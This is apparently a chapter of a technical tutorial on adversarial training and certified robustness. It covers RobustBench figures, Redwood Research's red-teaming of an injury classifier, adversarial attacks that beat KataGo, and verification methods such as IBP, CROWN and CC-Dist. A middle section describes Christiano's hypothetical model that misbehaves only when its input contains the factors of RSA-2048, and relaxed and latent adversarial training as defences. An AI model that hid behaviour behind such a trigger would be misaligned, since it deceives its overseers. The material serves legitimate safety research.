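Adversarial training aims to make the worst-case loss small, but it only reduces the loss on the inputs its attack finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, concludes that adversarial training cannot guarantee any level of robustness. Developers can only measure the trained network's robustness against the attacks they know.

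For example, the highest loss PGD reaches on a picture might be 0.2, which means the network still gives the correct class a probability of about 82%. Another allowed change to the picture might raise the loss to 5 and cut that probability to below 1%, but the training loss would include only the 0.2. Training the network to resist the first change would also protect it against the second only if both exploit the same weakness.

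Running the attack again from other starting points does not rule out a harmful change. If PGD fails from 1,000 random starting points, then with 95% confidence it would succeed from fewer than about 0.3% of all starting points. This bound applies only to PGD, and a different attack might find a harmful change straight away.

The left-hand side can also fall because the network has become harder to search, without becoming any safer. This happened to the students trained at a temperature of 30, whose gradients vanished. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, therefore lists two robust accuracies for each network: one under AutoAttack, and the best known figure after any further attacks. One network from 2020 kept 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% under a further evaluation, while one from 2021 kept 71.28% and 64.20%. New attacks can only lower such figures. Only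 a proof could establish a lower bound, and verifiers can prove almost nothing about ordinary adversarially trained networks at this radius.

### When the testers stop

Christiano illustrated the problem with a hypothetical system whose Nth failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A day of testing finds 16 failures and a year finds 24. A thousand testers working for a year would find only ten more. If a million copies of the system are then deployed for a year, and each runs into failures as fast as one tester would, they reach the 44th failure.

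The numbers are invented, and ordinary users do not search for failures as hard as testers do, though attackers may search harder. But the argument depends only on the assumptions that rarer failures always remain and that the world presents many more situations than testers can try. Christiano thought both were realistic because nature is far more complex than any training procedure.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

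The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, at a radius of 8/255. By early 2024 the record was about 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined whether more computation would close the rest of the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the resulting loss. For perfect synthetic images, one of them is

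$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on the same budget, beat it by about one percentage point. A bigger training run then produced a network with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

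That network ranks first on RobustBench. A modified version scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted slow progress. By their formulas, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed. This estimate extrapolates very far from one family of networks and one training recipe, and the researchers say that better algorithms could reduce the computation required.

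Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. Assuming the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one.

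The panel had only three people, all insiders, but the result matters for anyone writing a specification. A perfect classifier should sometimes break the rule "No change of up to 8/255 may alter the label", because such a change sometimes turns the picture into one of something else. Most of the network's failures are still on valid images, though, and excluding the invalid ones raises its robust accuracy only to 79.49%.

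### The price in accuracy and data

The network at the top of RobustBench misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 50. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones. The robust networks' standard accuracy averaged 87.49%, which is 12 points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The 7.6-point gap is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training reduces standard accuracy, because part of the 12-point gap reflects differences in architecture. The ten most robust networks are less than 6 points below the best ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between matched architectures is 17.5 points.

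Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because a robust network must not rely on any detail that a change of 8/255 could erase or fake, even if that detail is a reliable clue in ordinary pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adversarial training typically makes networks depend less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. On CIFAR-10, they also found that it makes a network's internal features less diverse.

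Adversarial training also needs far more data than ordinary training because of robust overfitting. As training continues, the training loss keeps falling and standard accuracy holds steady, but robust accuracy on test images gets worse. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the network will resist even the same attack on new images, let alone attacks that nobody has tried.

The most effective remedy so far, according to Huang and colleagues, is to add synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They added between 1 million and 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the network at the top of RobustBench used 300 million. On the leaderboard, the WideResNet-70-16 architecture scored 57.14% in 2020 with the original images alone and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million synthetic ones, but this is only a rough measure of the benefit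 because other parts of the training recipe had also changed. Generating the attacks also adds computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten PGD steps per image takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Injuries in fiction

The catastrophic failures that worried Christiano have no easily stated limits, unlike the changes an attacker may make to an image classifier's input. In a project Christiano proposed, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, started with a language model that continues stories by one sentence and trained a classifier to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character.

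As in Christiano's proposal, a slow, careful judge supervises the training, and a fast model takes over after deployment. Here the judge is a group of people.

The researchers trained the first classifier on excerpts of fan fiction and machine-written continuations. Contractors then wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce many more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the new failures to the training data, kept the total number of examples the same, and trained a new classifier.

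Before adversarial training, a contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure. Afterwards it took 44 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. The final classifier also resisted attacks designed against the earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had probably introduced few new weaknesses.

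The four classifiers performed about equally well on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two or three of them. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

An average-case test would therefore have rated all four classifiers as equal and excellent. Yet at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor with the tool could find about 18 failures in the best of them in an eight-hour day. In Christiano's illustration, fixing a single failure doubles the search time. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" when Filan interviewed him in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

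The classifier had only 304 million weights and trained on fewer than 5,000 tool-assisted failures. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to face the same kind of problem. The contractors' times may also make the final classifier look more robust than it was, because contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found more blatant ones.

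### Go programs

Go is a good test of whether a much more capable model still has the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose it for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) because robustness should be easier to achieve there. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit.

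Researchers had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger to it.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a fraction of a percent of its practice games from ring positions. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved program. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

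They then trained new attackers that could query the defended program's network but not read its weights. The table gives the attackers' win rates. Searching more steps per move lets a program look further ahead but makes it play more slowly. For KataGo, 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New attacker's strategy | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
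| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

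Adversarial training worked against the attacks it covered. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds the other program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. But training new attackers took little compute. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much training compute as its victim, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find the differences subtle and the attacks no harder to defend against, but learning to handle some rings gave the programs little protection against the next variation. This is another form of the lower-bound problem, because training had removed the failures that the search found but left similar ones.

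After nine rounds, extra search helped the program against one attacker, cutting its losses from 81% of games at 512 steps per move to 4% at 4,096. This gain came from running the same network more slowly, and it is the sort of advantage that makes a slow model attractive as a teacher. Extra search did not stop every attacker, since the ninth still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 steps.

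Writing in 2024, Tseng and colleagues noted that large language models also fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs.

### Making the adversary's job easier

In the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Reducing the compute needed to find attacks would allow many more rounds, and Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed and latent adversarial training as possible ways to do this. Both methods let the adversary succeed without producing an input that makes the model fail.

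Searching for actual inputs cannot find some failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Christiano's example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had factored at the time. The model could recognise the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce such an input. If someone published the factors years later, they could appear in the model's input during deployment.

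Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed further, lets the adversary describe a class of inputs instead, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then uses tools for examining the model's internal workings to estimate how the model would behave on those inputs.

In Hubinger's version, the penalty during training depends on two probabilities: that an input fitting the description turns up in deployment, and that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose one input in a billion fits the description and the model misbehaves on 90% of those inputs. A service with a million queries a day should expect a failure about once every three years. Because the penalty depends on the first probability, the adversary gains almost nothing by describing a situation that will almost certainly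 never occur.

A sound judgement about a whole class covers inputs that nobody can produce. A verifier provides one when it bounds the loss for every image within 8/255 of a given picture. The overseer's judgement is only an estimate, however, and Hubinger sets out what would have to be true for it to count as a guarantee:

- When the overseer rates the risk as low, it really is low, even for inputs that the overseer cannot sample.
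- If the model is dangerous, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a model that satisfies the overseer.

The overseer is also an amplified version of the model in training, so it may share the model's faults. Hubinger discusses how one might meet these conditions but does not prove that any of them holds.

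Latent adversarial training is another way to avoid having to find a triggering input. The adversary changes the model's internal activations directly, within some limit, and training corrects the resulting behaviour. If the factors of RSA-2048 would switch on a particular internal signal, the adversary can switch on that signal without knowing the factors.

Latent adversarial training would give a guarantee if the allowed changes included every activation pattern that a real input could cause and none of the allowed patterns led to a bad output, but it establishes neither condition. A limit on the changes that is too tight may exclude the pattern a rare input would cause, while one that is too loose makes the model withstand patterns no input could cause, which may reduce its ordinary performance. Even with the right limit, the adversary has to search among the allowed changes, and the worst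 loss it finds is again only a lower bound on the true worst loss.

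## Why adversarially trained networks are hard to prove robust

An attack can show that an image is unsafe by finding a single harmful change. To show that an image is safe, a verifier has to account for every allowed change at once. For a network $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it looks for the smallest margin that the correct class has over any other class:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\min_{i\neq y}\;\big(f_y(x+\delta)-f_i(x+\delta)\big)$$

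Here $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If the smallest margin is positive, no allowed change to the image makes the network misclassify it, and the image counts towards certified accuracy. If the smallest margin is negative, some allowed change gives another class a higher logit than the correct one. The verifier lets each pixel value vary over an interval, so one proof covers every allowed version of the image.

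### On, off or undecided

Most of the networks in this research use ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so on any given input it is either on or off. If every neuron kept the same state across all the allowed changes to an image, the network would be a single linear function there, and a verifier could find the smallest margin almost instantly. A neuron is stable on that image if it keeps its state across all those changes, and unstable if it is on for some and off for others. With $n$ unstable neurons, a verifier may have to consider up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off states, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about $10^{15}$ for fifty.

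Guy Katz and collaborators proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) recount in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every network, whether one exists.

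Proving robustness is hard because ReLUs can easily act as logic gates. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A large enough network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and finding an input that changes the network's answer can be as hard as finding values that make the formula true. The full construction needs extra neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. This difficulty applies to the worst case, and some networks are much easier to verify.

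Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the image is safe or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier only computes a lower bound on the smallest margin, which takes much less time. A positive bound proves that the image is safe, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive.

### One example, three ways

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least expensive incomplete verifier. It passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, and each input lies within a distance $r$ of a centre $\mu$. The outputs then lie within $r'$ of $\mu'$, where

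$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and $|W|$ is the matrix with every minus sign removed. For a ReLU, IBP simply applies the function to both ends of the interval.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, and let its output be the margin:

$$f(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of $x$, so the margin's true minimum is 0.5 and the network is safe. IBP bounds each neuron separately. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs something in [0, 1], and IBP bounds the margin below by 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the network safe. The margin could only be −0.5 if both neurons output 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Albarghouthi gives a simpler case, a network that computes $x + (-x)$. Its output is always 0, but for $x$ in [0, 1] the interval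 bounds are −1 and 1.

Branch and bound recovers the proof by splitting the input range in two. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first outputs at most 1, so IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second outputs at most 1, so the bound is again 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so every input is safe.

On a real network, the verifier usually splits on neurons instead of inputs. It picks an unstable neuron, computes one bound with the neuron on and another with it off, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. With $n$ unstable neurons, there can be up to $2^n$ cases, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bound becomes positive, so it often needs far fewer. The number of unstable neurons still matters more than the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs,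 of which 100 need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

A tighter bound can also avoid the split. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These two bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. Verifiers such as CROWN use linear bounds of this kind, which preserve information about how the neurons depend on the same input. The bounds are still loose in places. At $x=0$, each allows an output of 0.5 when the true output is 0. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split anyway.

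How much of a network's robustness one can prove therefore depends heavily on the verifier. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared three verifiers on seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. One network was trained on IBP bounds, and another with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with a small share of the IBP loss.

| Training method | Proved by IBP | Proved by linear bounds | Proved with branch and bound | Survived attacks |
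|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Someone who had only IBP would conclude that the second network has almost no provable robustness, although it has more than the first.

### What the attack loss ignores

The adversarial training loss depends on the network's output at the attacked image, but not on how many neurons switch between active and inactive on the way to that image, or on how wide a verifier's bounds are. Two networks can therefore have identical outputs, and so identical adversarial losses, while one is much harder to verify.

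In the small example, adding the terms $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ and $-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, computed by two separate neurons, leaves the output unchanged for every $x$ because they cancel exactly. No attack could detect the difference. But IBP bounds the terms separately, and the second can be as low as −15, so the lower bound on the margin falls from −0.5 to −15.5. The network also has two more unstable neurons. Training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but large weights that nearly cancel have much the same effect, and an attack loss has no term that directly discourages them.

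Adversarial training makes verification somewhat easier than ordinary training does. In a purely linear network, the slopes that an attack exploits are the weights, so training against attacks pushes the weights towards zero. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar tendency in networks with ReLUs. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched on or off. This share was much lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and lower still after certified training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1 (a tenth of the pixel range), a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

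### Training for stable neurons

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues tried to make adversarially trained networks easier to verify by changing the training. They started with a small MNIST network trained against attacks of radius 0.1. Given an hour per image, a complete verifier could prove this network robust on only 19 of the first 100 test images.

Two standard ways of simplifying a network made it much easier to verify. The researchers added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and then set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. With both changes, the verifier proved 89.13% of all 10,000 test images safe, with a limit of only 120 seconds per image. Standard accuracy fell slightly, from 99.17% to 98.99%. Removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off raised the proved share to 91.58%.

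They then added a penalty for instability itself. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted sum, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l)$$

A neuron with bounds of −1 and 2 may be on or off, and its penalty is about 0.76. With bounds of 1 and 2, the neuron is always on and the penalty is about −1. Training lowers the penalty by moving both bounds to the same side of zero. On MNIST, this training made verification 4 to 13 times faster and reduced standard accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

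On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The penalty made the network easier to attack, but certified accuracy still rose, mainly because the verifier finished more proofs within the time limit. A developer who selected networks by accuracy under PGD would have picked the one trained without the penalty.

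Size had a similar effect. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a larger network trained with the same penalty scored 93.25% under PGD, slightly better than the small one's 92.05%. But the verifier proved only 59.60% of images safe for the larger network (on the first 1,000 images), compared with 80.68% for the small one.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that its training method produces more stable neurons and generally shorter verification times than other methods. Short average times can be misleading, though, because a verifier can also finish quickly by finding an adversarial example, as it did for some adversarially trained networks in that comparison.

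### How little one can prove about the teachers

The 2018 remedies are not enough for today's larger networks. The standard seven-layer network in this research has more than 10 million weights. De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, trained or reused adversarially trained versions of it as teachers for provably robust students, and also tried to verify the teachers. De Palma's teachers also had L1 regularisation.

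| Teacher | Radius | Empirical robust accuracy | Proved safe | Images tried | Time limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 500 | 600 s |
| De Palma, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 500 | 600 s |
| De Palma, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | 500 | 600 s |
| Melis and colleagues, MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | None | 10 | 1,000 s |

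In the first row, AutoAttack failed on nearly three-quarters of the test images, but the verifier completed a proof for six images out of 500. At the larger radius of 8/255, it completed none. The verifier did better on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where it proved about half as many images safe as survived the attacks. A smaller radius leaves fewer neurons unstable, which may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because the verifier completed no proofs for the ImageNet teacher at the same radius.

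The MNIST result is striking because MNIST is an easy benchmark, but ten images are very few. If they are typical, we can conclude from ten failures in a row, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of images are provable. We cannot conclude that the share is near zero, because if 17.4% were provable, as for the TinyImageNet teacher, ten failures in a row would still happen about 15% of the time. Mao and colleagues had released the MNIST teacher and report the same outcome for it, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence.

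The samples are small because each failed proof attempt uses the whole time limit. On De Palma's first teacher, about 72% of CIFAR-10 images survive AutoAttack but have not been proved robust. Running the verifier for 600 seconds on every such image in the 10,000-image test set would take 50 days on one machine. Raising the limit may not help much. If each unstable neuron doubles the work, ten times as much time is enough for only three more neurons.

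### Not proved does not mean unsafe

For 72% of the images, AutoAttack found no adversarial example but no proof of robustness exists, so the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%.

There is some reason to expect a figure near the top of that range, because where verifiers finish, their results mostly match those of strong attacks. For the IBP-trained network in Mao and colleagues' comparison, 56.10% of images survived the attacks and 55.99% were proved robust, so the attacks missed an adversarial example for at most about one image in a thousand.

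However, that network was trained to be easy to bound. Mao and colleagues point out that having fewer unstable neurons also makes it easier for gradient-based attacks to find the worst case. Adversarially trained networks have more unstable neurons, so attacks may miss the worst case more often. The agreement on certified networks is encouraging, but it cannot replace a proof that the teachers are robust.

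Anyone who needs a guarantee has to count an undecided image as a failure, but someone judging whether a network is a good teacher should not. A teacher with 1.2% certified accuracy may still give robust answers on most images, and a student can learn from those answers even if no one can prove them robust.

### A conflicting result from 2026

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report that adversarial training produced more provable networks on CIFAR-10 than certified training did. They verified 512 random test images at each radius, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

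| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

Some researchers conclude that certified training works on simple images such as MNIST digits but not on CIFAR-10, possibly because interval bounds become too loose when the input has more dimensions. If they are right, developers should not always prefer certified training.

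The comparison was uneven because Deshmukh and colleagues trained the PGD network at a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, and the IBP network at 2/255, about 0.008. The test radii went up to roughly the IBP network's training radius, which was a quarter of the PGD network's. This probably favoured the PGD network, but it does not explain why the IBP network had no proofs at roughly its own training radius. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, IBP training at 2/255 gave a certified accuracy of 55.99% on the same dataset, and the adversarially trained network had no proofs for the first ten images.

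Failed IBP training is a likelier explanation than the number of dimensions, since the IBP-trained network in *Veriphi* did no better than the ordinary one at any radius. The architecture may have contributed, because this small network applies the same layers repeatedly and interval bounds get looser with every layer they pass through. The number of dimensions is not a convincing explanation because TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many input values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and Mao and colleagues still certified 19.82% of them at 1/255 after IBP training, with a network whose standard accuracy was only 26.77%. Deshmukh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the architecture they tested and say that further experiments would have to separate the effect of dimension from that of more complex images.

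Some of the figures are also hard to believe. *Veriphi* defines an image as verified only if the correct class provably wins, so 94% verified implies a standard accuracy of at least 94% on those images. The paper reports no standard accuracies. Mao and colleagues' much larger network reached 91.27% with ordinary training and 78.71% after PGD training at 8/255.

The MNIST results are contradictory. The share of images verified for the IBP network rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. For a fixed network, the share cannot rise as the radius grows, because a proof for a larger radius also covers every smaller one. Drawing a different random sample of 512 images for each radius might shift the share by a few points, but not by 59. Either the figures come from different networks or something went wrong in the measurement.

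*Veriphi* is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training is the better route to certificates on CIFAR-10. There is better evidence, from 2018, for the more modest claim that small adversarially trained networks can be proved robust at small radii. Xiao and colleagues proved 45.53% of CIFAR-10 test images safe at 2/255 for a small adversarially trained network, after L1 regularisation and pruning but without their penalty on unstable neurons. The network's standard accuracy was 64.64%, against 88.23% for De Palma's teacher at the same radius.

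## Training a provable student with help from an unproved teacher

Unlike adversarial training, certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the loss. The resulting networks can be verified, but they misclassify far more ordinary images than adversarially trained networks do. Two methods from 2026 recover some of the lost accuracy by giving the provable network an adversarially trained teacher, even though verifiers can prove almost nothing about that teacher.

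### Training on an upper bound

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, IBP gives a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on the margin of the correct class over each other class $i$, valid for every allowed change. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, so using the bounds in their place gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{IBP}(x,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)\;\ge\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)$$

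The inequality holds because no allowed change can push a margin below its bound. If $\mathcal{L}_{IBP}$ falls below log 2, about 0.69, the sum is less than 1, so every bound is positive and the network is provably robust on that image. Training on this loss therefore also produces proofs for training images, but test images need separate proofs.

The toy network with the margin $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows how IBP training can reduce a network's sensitivity more than safety requires. The margin's true minimum is 0.5, but IBP gives −0.5, so the IBP loss is 0.97 when the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Suppose the network multiplies $x$ by a trainable weight $w$ before the two neurons. The IBP bound becomes $1.5 - 2w$, so training lowers the loss by shrinking $w$. Once $w$ is below 0.75, IBP can prove the network safe. But the network was already safe at $w = 1$, so training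 shrank $w$ only to satisfy a loose bound. In an image classifier, the same effect weakens responses that help to tell cats from dogs.

The bounds on an untrained network are so wide that training usually starts with a radius of zero. In De Palma's runs at 2/255, the network trained on unaltered images for the first of 160 passes over the data, and the radius then grew over the next 80.

The best IBP-trained networks in Mao and colleagues' benchmark had standard accuracies of 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255. These are about 21 and 30 points below the accuracies of De Palma's adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture.

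### Why the loosest bound trains best

Training on tighter bounds consistently gives worse networks than training on IBP, even though a tighter bound should put less unnecessary pressure on the network. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Nikola Jovanović and collaborators, who found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

CROWN's linear bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. To bound an unstable ReLU from below, a common version of CROWN uses the constant 0 if the neuron's interval extends further below zero than above it, and the line $x$ otherwise. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ has a true minimum of 0 for $x$ between −1 and some positive $u$. If $u$ is just below 1, CROWN uses the constant, and its lower bound on the function is $-u$, or about −1. If $u$ is just above 1, CROWN uses the line, and the bound is exactly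 0. A tiny change in a weight can thus move the bound by about 1, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. IBP gives $-u$ in both cases, which is looser in the second case but changes smoothly.

Melis and colleagues cite a finding by Mao and other researchers that IBP-based training also tightens a network's interval bounds, while other training methods do not. IBP alone can therefore prove nearly everything about an IBP-trained network that branch and bound can. But a developer who plans to run branch and bound afterwards does not need bounds that tight, and can give up some tightness for accuracy.

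### Mixing the attack with the bound

De Palma and five co-authors developed this idea in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). A loss is expressive if a weight α moves it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1, never decreasing on the way. The simplest example is MTL-IBP, which averages the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MTL} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_{adv}),y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{IBP}(x,y)$$

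Here $x_{adv}$ is the altered image that the attack finds. CC-IBP averages the margins instead and then computes the loss once. If $m_i(x_{adv})$ is the margin over class $i$ on the attacked image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\,m_i(x_{adv})+\alpha\,\underline{m}_i]}\Big)$$

For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. Suppose there are two classes, the attacked image has a margin of 2, the IBP bound is −20 and α is 0.01. CC-IBP averages the margins to 1.78, for a loss of 0.16. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.33, of which 0.20 comes from the IBP term. Loose bounds produce such large losses that even a weight of 1% has a strong effect. At 2/255, De Palma used an α of 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, both needed 0.5.

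SABR, a method from 2023, computes the IBP loss on a smaller box within the region of allowed changes. It uses an attack to find a harmful point, then draws a box of radius λε around that point, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. The smaller box gives much tighter bounds but leaves out nearly all the allowed images. With λ = 0.1, it covers a tenth of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, or one part in $10^{3072}$ of the full volume.

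In all three methods, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to bound the worst case, so a low loss proves nothing, even about a training image. The proofs have to come from a verifier after training. But the networks have higher certified and standard accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the MTL-IBP network that beat the IBP network on certified accuracy also had higher standard accuracy, 78.82% against 67.49%. That is still more than nine points below the standard accuracy of De Palma's teacher.

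### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to CC-IBP. The student has to match the teacher's features, meaning the activations that feed the final layer. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's under every allowed change, which would mean minimising

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^t(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

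where $h$ stands for the student's features and $h^t$ for the teacher's. This maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-Dist also blends an attack with an interval bound. For each feature $i$, IBP gives a lower and an upper end, $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$, and CC-Dist moves both towards the feature's value on the attacked image:

$$\underline{h}_i^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,h_i(x_{adv})+\alpha\,\underline{h}_i,\qquad \overline{h}_i^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,h_i(x_{adv})+\alpha\,\overline{h}_i$$

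It then penalises whichever end is further from the teacher's feature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC\text{-}Dist}=\mathcal{L}_{CC}+\beta\sum_i\max\Big\{\big(\underline{h}_i^{\alpha}-h_i^t(x)\big)^2,\;\big(\overline{h}_i^{\alpha}-h_i^t(x)\big)^2\Big\}$$

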